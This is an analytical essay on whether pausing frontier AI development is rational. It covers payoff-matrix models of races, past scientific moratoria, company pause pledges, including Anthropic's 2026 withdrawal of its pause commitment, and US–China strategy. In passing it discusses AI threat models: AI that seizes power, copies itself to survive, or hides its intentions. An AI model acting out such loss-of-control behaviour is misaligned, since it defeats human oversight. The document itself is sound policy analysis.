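Juvshik, a philosopher at Clemson University, compared the problem to climate policy. The Paris Agreement is voluntary, so if the European Union and China cut their emissions, the United States and India can benefit while continuing to pollute. He expected companies to free ride on an AI pause in the same way. He wanted enforceable rules, with heavy fines and the power to shut experiments down, though he admitted that other countries could still free ride on one country's rules.

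The comparison with climate fails if the danger is large enough. A country that burns coal gets most of the benefit and suffers little of the harm from its emissions, but a company that loses control of its AI is in as much danger as everyone else. Grace modeled the resulting incentives as games. A player loses 1 unit by building, a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units, and each player loses 10 units in a disaster.

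| Outcome | No risk of disaster | Certain disaster if anyone builds | 50% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Both build | −1 each | −11 each | −6 each |
| One builds alone: the builder gets | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| One builds alone: the other gets | −10 | −10 | −10 |

With no risk of disaster, this is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 50 per cent risk, it is an assurance game. If disaster is certain, neither player should build, whatever the other does.

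On Grace's numbers, a player in the assurance game who faces a 50 per cent risk should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the other player will. Below a 45 per cent risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Grace reported that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, well below that threshold.

But she had made the payoffs up, and the result depends heavily on them. In her table, extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If a player considers extinction ten times as bad, a loss of 100, the prisoner's dilemma ends once the risk of extinction reaches about 8 per cent. At 10 per cent, the player is in an assurance game, but must still be 80 per cent sure that the other side will pause before pausing itself. How bad people consider extinction relative to defeat therefore matters as much as how likely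 they think it is.

Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which a player can do best by going slowly while its rival races. In her example, AI built without adequate safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. Putting everything into safety cuts the player's chance of winning from 50 per cent to zero, but the rival's system gets half the benefit of that work. With those inputs, the player does best by putting everything into safety. The argument would be much weaker if the rival didn't use the research, and a sceptic will doubt that it would. Grace called her models flawed and claimed only that they made the case for racing much less obvious.

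Grace made the same argument without numbers in a 2023 essay for Time. In her analogy, a crowd is standing on thin ice, and everyone could reach riches on the far shore by walking carefully. But one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that he himself could sprint more carefully than Bob. If the ice breaks, the sprinter drowns too, so sprinting is a mistake unless he is fairly sure that someone else will do it anyway. Grace acknowledged that the people making the decisions may see it differently, since researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care far more than most people whether Meta beats Microsoft.

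### Technologies that people have held back

Grace listed technologies that people had slowed or abandoned because of safety or ethics, including nuclear power, geoengineering, genetically modified food and human cloning. The list was a reply to the many critics who assumed that someone will build any valuable technology. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Useful things can also take a long time without any opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

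The list is good evidence that technology is not inevitable, but weaker evidence about AI, because the temptation to go ahead varies so much from case to case. Supporters of the letter relied especially on two of these cases.

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create dangerous microbes. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the work to resume but kept some experiments off limits.

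Few laboratories could do these experiments at the time, and public funders paid for much of the research, so a scientist who broke the halt risked losing grants and colleagues' respect. The main reward for breaking it was the chance to publish first. There was already some commercial interest, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974. But Genentech, the first big company in the field, was not founded until 1976, and its insulin reached patients only in 1982. The halt was also narrow and short, and everyone knew a meeting would decide what to do next.

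The other case was reproductive cloning. It has far more possible defectors, since many fertility clinics and laboratories could try it, and bans differ from country to country. Yet there is no confirmed case of a cloned human. Grace considered this a striking example because countries held back without any explicit agreement, even though cloning might have made them more competitive.

I would put less weight on human cloning as a precedent because the temptation to clone people is small. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts, so anyone who tried the same with people could expect many failed pregnancies and public disgust. A country hoping to benefit from cloned citizens would have to wait about twenty years for them to grow up, and few parents want a clone. Somebody may defect anyway, as happened with gene editing, a related case. A scientist in China edited the genes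 of babies, and the Chinese government imprisoned him.

The frontier developers of 2023 were few, like the DNA laboratories of 1974, but they had far more to gain by continuing. Tim Hwang, the head of the data company FiscalNote, described an arms race of "tens of billions of dollars" between the largest technology companies. A laboratory that kept training could sell the result within months. Asilomar shows that a small group can stop briefly when the immediate rewards are modest, and cloning shows that restraint can last when hardly anyone wants the product. Neither case is much of a guide to an industry that already makes money from what it would have to give up.

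### How a short pause could become a long one

In September 2023, participants in an online debate about pausing AI argued over whether a pause would resemble the DNA moratorium, which ended within a year, or the bans on human cloning, which have no end in sight. One opponent of a long pause estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that an open-ended legal restriction would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. An AI pause might also become permanent if companies had to prove safety before resuming, because nobody knows how to prove that a system is not hiding its intentions.

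A long pause would also become harder to enforce over time. The same opponent estimated that human-level AI might eventually be trained with computation that cost about $1 million in 2023, and that the price would keep falling. An international ban that raised hardware prices elevenfold might delay this by only about a decade. After that, enforcement would mean monitoring ordinary computers and suppressing ordinary research, perhaps through a global police state. Any country that refused to join could become enormously rich, and governments have failed to eliminate even tax havens, where the reward for defecting is much smaller.

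The most ambitious argument for a long delay came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had reasoned two decades earlier that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worth it if it cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. His calculation values the lives of future people as much as those of people alive now, and the future could contain an astronomical number of them. The opponent of a long pause objected that this gives too little weight to living people, who would miss the cures and wealth that AI might bring. Supporters can defend a pause of a few years without such an extreme argument. It would give researchers more time to make AI safe and governments more time to write rules, and it would end long before anyone could train a dangerous system at home.

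The two sides were closer on principle than this suggests. The same opponent agreed that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but did not think the evidence available in 2023 came close to showing that it was.

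## Promises to stop under stated conditions, 2018 to February 2026

The 2023 letter asked companies to stop immediately, but they preferred to promise to stop later if specific conditions were met. OpenAI had made such a promise in 2018, Anthropic made a more detailed one six months after the letter, and 16 companies signed a joint version in 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the central part of its promise and gave competition as a main reason.

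### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. By AGI, it meant AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. The typical trigger for the promise would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

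OpenAI's promise is unusual because it would give way to a rival instead of waiting for rivals to stop. If every developer kept such a promise, the race would end in something like a merger, which Armstrong and colleagues had suggested as a remedy. But the Charter names no one outside OpenAI to judge whether the rival is close to AGI and careful enough, so OpenAI could always avoid stopping by concluding that the rival wasn't safe enough. Outsiders also can't observe when the chance of success within two years passes one half, because that chance is a forecast.

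In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one way the company had given itself good incentives. Euronews (2026) reported in April 2026 that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, although the Charter was still on its website in June. Altman also wrote in April that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. The Charter's clause would have done nearly the opposite by concentrating the work in one project.

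### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) published that September, was far more specific. It sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely copied from the US government's levels for dangerous germs. Anthropic's models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required certain precautions. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models reached a level before that level's precautions were in place.

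Anthropic would test for the next level at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computation. It designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so that training could safely continue between tests. If a model passed the danger point, the company would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

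Anthropic anticipated that rivals' behavior could be used as an excuse, and wrote in a footnote to its policy that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It allowed for substantially loosening the policy only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

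But Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself, and the policy gave no outsider the power to enforce it. The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external advisory body. This was a much easier way to avoid stopping than invoking the emergency clause.

The people who designed such policies had wanted some flexibility. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and later joined Anthropic. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes METR's original proposal that a cautious developer might continue if its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

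In May 2025 Anthropic decided it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was below level 3. It did not have to pause, because it had the required precautions ready, including programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky believes the company would not have built such strong defences without something like the policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. A promise to stop can therefore make a company more careful without making it stop, at least while the precautions are manageable.

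### Why Seoul needed a shared threshold

Governments had begun to take an interest in such promises at the first AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but the declaration set no limit on what anyone could build.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the level at which it considered a risk intolerable. According to the UK government, they also promised that in the most extreme circumstances they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause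 letter, welcomed the companies' commitments to halt their models.

The promise made no exception for what rivals do, but each company would decide which risks were intolerable, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Governments could offer advice, but no one was responsible for checking whether a company had exceeded its own limit, and a company could raise a limit it disliked.

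Because the companies set separate limits, they would also stop at different times, even if all 16 kept their word. If one company won't accept more than a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and another will accept 5 per cent, the stricter company must stop while its rival continues.

A common threshold would solve much of the problem. At the AI Seoul Summit, 27 nations, but not China, agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without precautions (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*).

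The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such threshold. France called it the AI Action Summit, and about 60 countries signed a statement that was mostly about access to AI, sustainability and trust. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and the British government complained that the statement did too little on national security and global governance. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The New Delhi summit of February 2026, which India called the AI Impact Summit, was mainly about how to spread AI's benefits, and its declaration set no limit on development either.

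California, New York and the European Union began to require large developers to publish safety frameworks. These laws gave officials something to enforce, but left companies to decide when, if ever, to stop. Karnofsky thinks no government has come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. By May 2025, all three companies had written that their precautions might depend on what others did.

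OpenAI added its exception in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. It promised to have safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development of one with "Critical" capability. If another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the release, announce the change, and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other company's. OpenAI's leaders make these judgements, with advice from an internal safety group.

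Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in February 2025, listed capability levels that call for stronger precautions and let the company's own governance bodies decide what to do when a model reached one. The company reasoned that some precautions do society little good unless every relevant developer takes them. Its decision to take them might therefore depend on whether other developers did.

Anthropic had already reversed the position in its 2023 footnote with version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, and it kept the new clause in version 2.2, in May 2025. Under this clause, if a rival had passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent precautions, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards," because it would be adding little to the risk. If it lowered them, it would admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the American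 government to regulate.

The argument that one more careless company adds little risk is better for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds little if it is no more capable than the first. But if the danger is that a company loses control of its own system, each company is a separate source of risk. Suppose four companies each run an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If one stops, the total risk falls from about 18.5 per cent to 14.3 per cent, which is nearly as large a drop as if it had been the only company.

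These exceptions could also trigger one another. If a company relaxes its safeguards because a rival is careless, another company may then use that as grounds to relax its own. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more careful than the other company slows this process, but its standard could still fall as the least careful developer's does.

### What Anthropic withdrew in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The company attributed the change to a collective-action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough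 to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. The company had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial was inconclusive about whether the risk was high. Safety had gained little support in the federal government. A single company might also be unable to take the precautions for higher levels. The research institute RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible." Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

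Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company must now publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It will grade itself on the goals but does not consider them binding. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the danger that other companies' systems already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the decision. Outside review is required only if a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk.

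An appendix still contains a promise to delay. It covers models that could produce in one year the AI progress that would take two years at the pace of 2018 to 2024.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
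| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor is close and careless, or nobody knows how careful it is | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the race that most worries people who want a pause. In the top row, a developer that is far ahead loses little by delaying, because it can take precautions and still finish first. The middle row is closer to what an assurance game requires, since Anthropic promises to match careful rivals. But Anthropic would need strong evidence about all of them, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the upsides and downsides of the appendix are both "pretty low." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from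 July, still has an appendix on competitors.

### The dispute over stopping alone

Semafor reported the change as a dropped pledge in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and the AI publication Transformer titled its article "The end of voluntary pauses." An Anthropic executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

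Karnofsky disputes that Anthropic ever bound itself. He says it could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments. He accepts that people could easily think the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The 2023 text supports the critics, since it contains the words "we commit to pause" and explicitly rules out rivals' conduct as an excuse. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford and London, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause.

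Karnofsky's main argument is that a company reaches the point where it can't show that its model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. If it paused alone in between, it would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. He adds that a company in the lead can more credibly propose that everyone stop, much as a winning chess player can offer a draw more credibly than a losing one. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but doesn't think anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a commitment.

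This is a good argument against stopping automatically at the first unclear test result. It is less convincing as a reason to keep going in general, because any company can regard itself as more responsible than whoever would overtake it, whether or not outsiders agree. One critic, in a comment reproduced under Karnofsky's post, had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments and was sadder that it seemed to be trying to shirk responsibility for the lack of regulation. Replying to a similar worry, Karnofsky says that companies were never going to take the most demanding precautions alone, and that regulators may as well know it.

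Karnofsky also says that the situation does not fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a lone pause as an opportunity. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would see it that way too, since racing against a paused rival brings the highest payoff. The situation would be different if those companies would also reject an enforceable joint pause. It would then be closer to deadlock, and Anthropic's official diagnosis of a collective-action problem would be wrong, at least about them. Karnofsky chose not to name the companies, so his claim is hard to check.

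### Why companies rewrite a promise before it applies

When a promise to pause binds only one company, that company has more to lose by keeping it as its rivals get closer. A six-month pause costs a company with a two-year lead some revenue, but a company with a two-month lead may lose its place at the front. Abandoning the promise doesn't become more embarrassing in the same way, and may become less so once other companies have weakened theirs.

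The timing follows from a simple calculation. Suppose a company would lose 50 units by stopping alone, more than that by openly breaking its promise, and 3 units in lost trust by rewriting the promise in advance. It gains by rewriting once it thinks there is more than a 6 per cent chance that the promise will soon force it to stop. If closer rivals raise the loss from stopping to 100 units, that threshold falls to 3 per cent. If the others would stop too and the loss were only 10 units, the threshold would rise to 30 per cent.

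Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that a model would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the old requirements in that time without a pause, possibly lasting years, or an equally severe slowdown. The company said openly that it was changing the policy before its models reached the higher levels. Karnofsky thought waiting until the last possible moment would send a much worse signal to other companies.

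Anthropic had already changed the policy at least twice shortly before a requirement applied. In 2023 it had promised to define its tests for level 4 before training any level 3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it activated the level 3 precautions. In May, the same month it activated them, it narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes, and they may have been good ones. It cited competition as one of its reasons only for version 3.0.

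Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite since February 2025, mainly because he thought the old policy had design flaws, and he denies that a sudden change in circumstances prompted it. One flaw, in his view, was that the policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could have badly damaged the company, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think anyone at Anthropic gave in. Still, a company could leave its promise unchanged and avoid stopping by deciding that the condition has not been met.

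Karnofsky does not believe any frontier developer will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. The halts and delays that companies carried out later in 2026 were short and mostly followed incidents involving their own systems. A promise would be harder to escape if someone outside the company had to approve changes to it, or could go to court when the company broke it. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave nobody outside the company a right comparable to the lenders' right to sue that allowed Schelling's corporation to borrow money.

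## Is racing rational for the United States and China? The dispute of 2024 to mid-2026

A government could force its own companies to keep their promises, but it would still have to decide what to do about other countries. For the United States, that mostly means China. Since 2024, many American officials, investors and AI researchers have argued that the United States must build AGI or superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every mental task) before China does. Their critics reply that such a race would be bad for the United States itself.

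### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give whoever controls it complete military dominance. Because AI systems would by then be speeding up AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, and "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind." He thinks the free world might not survive if China built superintelligence first.

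Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty fanciful. He argues that governments will take the danger seriously only once they understand how powerful these systems could be, and that by then they will also understand how much they could gain by winning the race. In his view, either side could break the treaty and reach a decisive lead before the other caught up. He adds that climate treaties have not gone well, even though they ought to be much easier.

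Hunter Ash, another opponent of a pause, argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AGI either. A country can build nuclear weapons and hold them in reserve to retaliate if attacked. But he argued that if AGI is as powerful as the people who fear it believe, building it and using it are the same act, and a country that hasn't built it has nothing to retaliate with. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes both men at length and disagrees with them.

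Supporters of racing also point out that delay would postpone the cures and wealth that AGI might bring. Safety researchers may need more capable systems to study, and might use them to do some of the research, so slowing AI development could also slow safety work.

American officials have adopted parts of this view. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race." According to *Against racing to AGI*, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting AGI first. OpenAI has also cited the competition with China in a smaller dispute, to oppose rules on the use of copyrighted material.

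### What a country gains by racing

*Against racing to AGI* expresses the case for racing as a set of payoffs, then changes three of them. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Outcome for one country | The racing view | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize | After counting the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
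| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The racing view treats the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper first argues that the risks make a race between them worth less to both countries than that view assumes. Besides an AI that seizes power, it lists misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that together bring down society, and a gradual, unintended transfer of power to machines. Better methods of making AI do what its builders want would directly prevent only the first of these. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time. Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test showing that a model is dangerous doesn't help if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping, and when AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long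 to study each generation of systems.

The paper then lowers the value of racing alone, because the winner may not get a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world. A one-step lead may not be enough, and a lead of many steps is hard to keep. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 keeps out the most determined states, so a rival could steal the leading model. It could also train its own systems on that model's answers, or sabotage the leader's data centres. A very fast burst of recursive self-improvement might produce a big enough lead, but would also make it more likely that no country controls the result.

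These two changes alone don't give either country a reason to stop racing. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether it races or not, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The paper produces an assurance game only by also raising the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation reduces the risks and may make war less likely. Someone who favours racing could object that this counts the benefits of an agreement before showing that one is possible.

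But the table also favors racing more than the paper's own argument does. A country that races alone runs many of the same risks as two countries racing each other, yet the paper lowers only the payoff for a joint race to reflect those risks. If racing alone also lost a point for risk, it would be worth 2, and joint restraint would be worth more, at 3, even without a bonus for cooperation.

### If superintelligence would win any war

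In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept the main premise of the case for racing, that superintelligence could overpower every army and disable every nuclear arsenal, but argue that it is a reason not to race. If the premise is true, China and Russia would have good reason to attack American data centres before superintelligence was built. They might not attack if they hadn't realised what it could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. Secrecy might protect the project, but so much electricity, so many chips and so many researchers would be hard to hide. If the rivals held off because they expected to win, they would have to be so close behind that the leader had no time for precautions.

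The same premise implies that losing control would be both worse and more likely. An AI that can defeat every army can also defeat the army of the country that built it. To get that far ahead of other AIs, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Even if its builders did control it, a handful of officials or executives would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which is a serious problem for an argument about defending democracy.

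This reasoning works only against people who expect a sudden and decisive advantage. Someone who thinks AI will strengthen countries gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did, has less reason to fear an attack, but also less reason to fear coming second.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will. Aschenbrenner would be unlikely to accept that winning is worth only a fifth as much as a joint halt.

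In another of their examples, the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which the Americans consider just as bad. A country that cares only about its own survival should build it. But if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 to 5 per cent, the same country should not, even though the risk of losing control would still be 10 per cent.

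### How much danger it takes to change the game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a formula for Grace's point that the game depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. If *W* is the gain from winning safely and *D* is the harm from a disaster, racing against a rival that has already stopped is worthwhile only while the chance of disaster is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). When a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent. Ash had said the danger would have to be well above that. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

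How bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a country can't lose to a rival that has stopped. But it does matter when a country is unsure whether its rival will stop. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance of a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back only if it is at least 63 per cent sure that the other will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 84 per cent sure. Aschenbrenner's warning about second place is therefore still a reason to demand better evidence of what China is doing, even in an assurance game.

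One reader of the essay objected that the prize may be much bigger for the people who make the decision, because a leader who expects to die of old age might hope that superintelligence would let him live almost forever. The author replied that government leaders weren't thinking about this, although the heads of AI companies might be.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds a similar threshold for two countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. In the model, accelerating creates a risk that reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*. The first country to reach AGI gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and *x* is the chance that a country developing at the normal speed beats one that accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. For example, if the first country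 gets 10, the second gets 4, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, accelerating is worth an extra 1.2 on average. The two countries can then trust each other to go slowly only if *c* is greater than 1.2.

This model describes pacing rather than a pause, because neither country stops. Abraham and colleagues extend it over many rounds and find that cooperation is easier while AGI still seems far off, if careful development earns more in the meantime.

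### When a leader or a laggard gains by pausing

In the models so far, the two countries have been equally capable. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), one can be ahead. Each country races or pauses, and the result is a safe win for one of them or a catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss between 0 and 1, and a catastrophe −*C* to each country. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leading country is, how much more the winner gains than the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain the technology is.

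In this model, pausing means taking such complete precautions that a country runs no risk if it wins the race. One of the countries always builds superintelligence in the end, so the model is of little use for judging a halt after which nobody builds it.

Consider two equally capable countries that think a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, so *C* is 1, and that get nothing for coming second. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A country that races accepts a risk, *h*, in exchange for speed. At the paper's higher level of uncertainty, its chance of beating a pausing rival is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*h*/0.2)). At a 5 per cent risk, that is a 56 per cent chance of winning. The win itself is worth 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9, so racing brings 0.506 on average. The paper's formulas give these payoffs at higher risks:

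| Chance of catastrophe if a racer wins | Rival pauses: pause | Rival pauses: race | Rival races: pause | Rival races: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.410 | 0.425 |
| 10% | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.315 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.219 | 0.275 |

If the rival pauses, pausing becomes the better choice at a risk of about 9 per cent, but if the rival races, racing is still better at all three levels of risk. The game has changed from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, but only just. At a 10 per cent risk, a country should pause only if it is more than 94 per cent sure that the other will. At 15 per cent, which Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of researchers, it needs to be about 70 per cent sure. Changing the assumed harm affects the result more than changing the risk. If a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good, a country that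 faces a 15 per cent risk should pause even if its rival races.

Now suppose one country is far enough ahead to win 80 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. The risk is still 15 per cent, and a catastrophe is again as bad as winning is good. The leader should pause whatever the other country does. Even against a racing laggard, pausing is worth 0.60 to the leader and racing only 0.53, because the leader will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard should race, because that raises its chance of winning from 20 to 35 per cent and its average payoff from 0.20 to 0.24.

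Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion. In this example, the laggard will join the leader's pause only if it thinks a catastrophe is at least 1.8 times as bad as winning is good. If the United States is ahead, China needs more convincing, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that the United States could stop first and China would follow.

In the model, a joint pause is easier for equally matched countries when uncertainty is greater or the winner's advantage is smaller. Doubling the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly halves how bad a catastrophe must be before each country will match the other's pause, from 1.6 to 0.8 times the value of winning. Cutting the winner's advantage by 30 per cent, with uncertainty still at 0.1, has nearly the same effect.

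Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, which would make a pause more attractive. But the government actions they cite, such as the Bletchley summit and the first AI safety institutes, date from 2023 and 2024, before the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. They also treat each country as a single decision-maker, although they acknowledge that American politicians have elections to win. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt. This is a reason to check their choice of evidence, but it doesn't affect whether their algebra is correct.

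### Restraint by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former head of Google Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, rejects both a race for dominance and a moratorium. They think a moratorium would fail because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because neither side could check whether the other had stopped. They expect an American project to dominate the world to fail too, because satellites could spot it and rivals could attack it.

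Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence instead. If one state seemed close to gaining dominance through AI, others would sabotage its project, and states that expected this would not try. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear war. Sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to firing missiles at a data centre. Because AI projects are fairly easy to damage, they think the leading powers are already in this position. To keep deterrence stable, they propose that states tell each other in advance how they would respond to provocations, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

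The threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. In a prisoner's dilemma where racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint is worth 3, a country does better on average under joint restraint if sabotage has more than a one in four chance of leaving a lone racer with nothing. MAIM is also an answer to part of Ash's argument. A country that has held back can't retaliate after its rival finishes a superintelligence, but it may be able to wreck the project beforehand.

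The main objection is that the threat could start the war it is supposed to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* points out that companies and governments will get better at defending important projects, perhaps with the help of AI. If hacking and covert sabotage stop working, only missiles will be left. A government might then bomb a data centre, possibly one owned by a nuclear power, because it wrongly believed a superintelligence was being trained there. It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because the most advanced AI keeps changing, and deterrence fails if one side doesn't know what the other will attack over.

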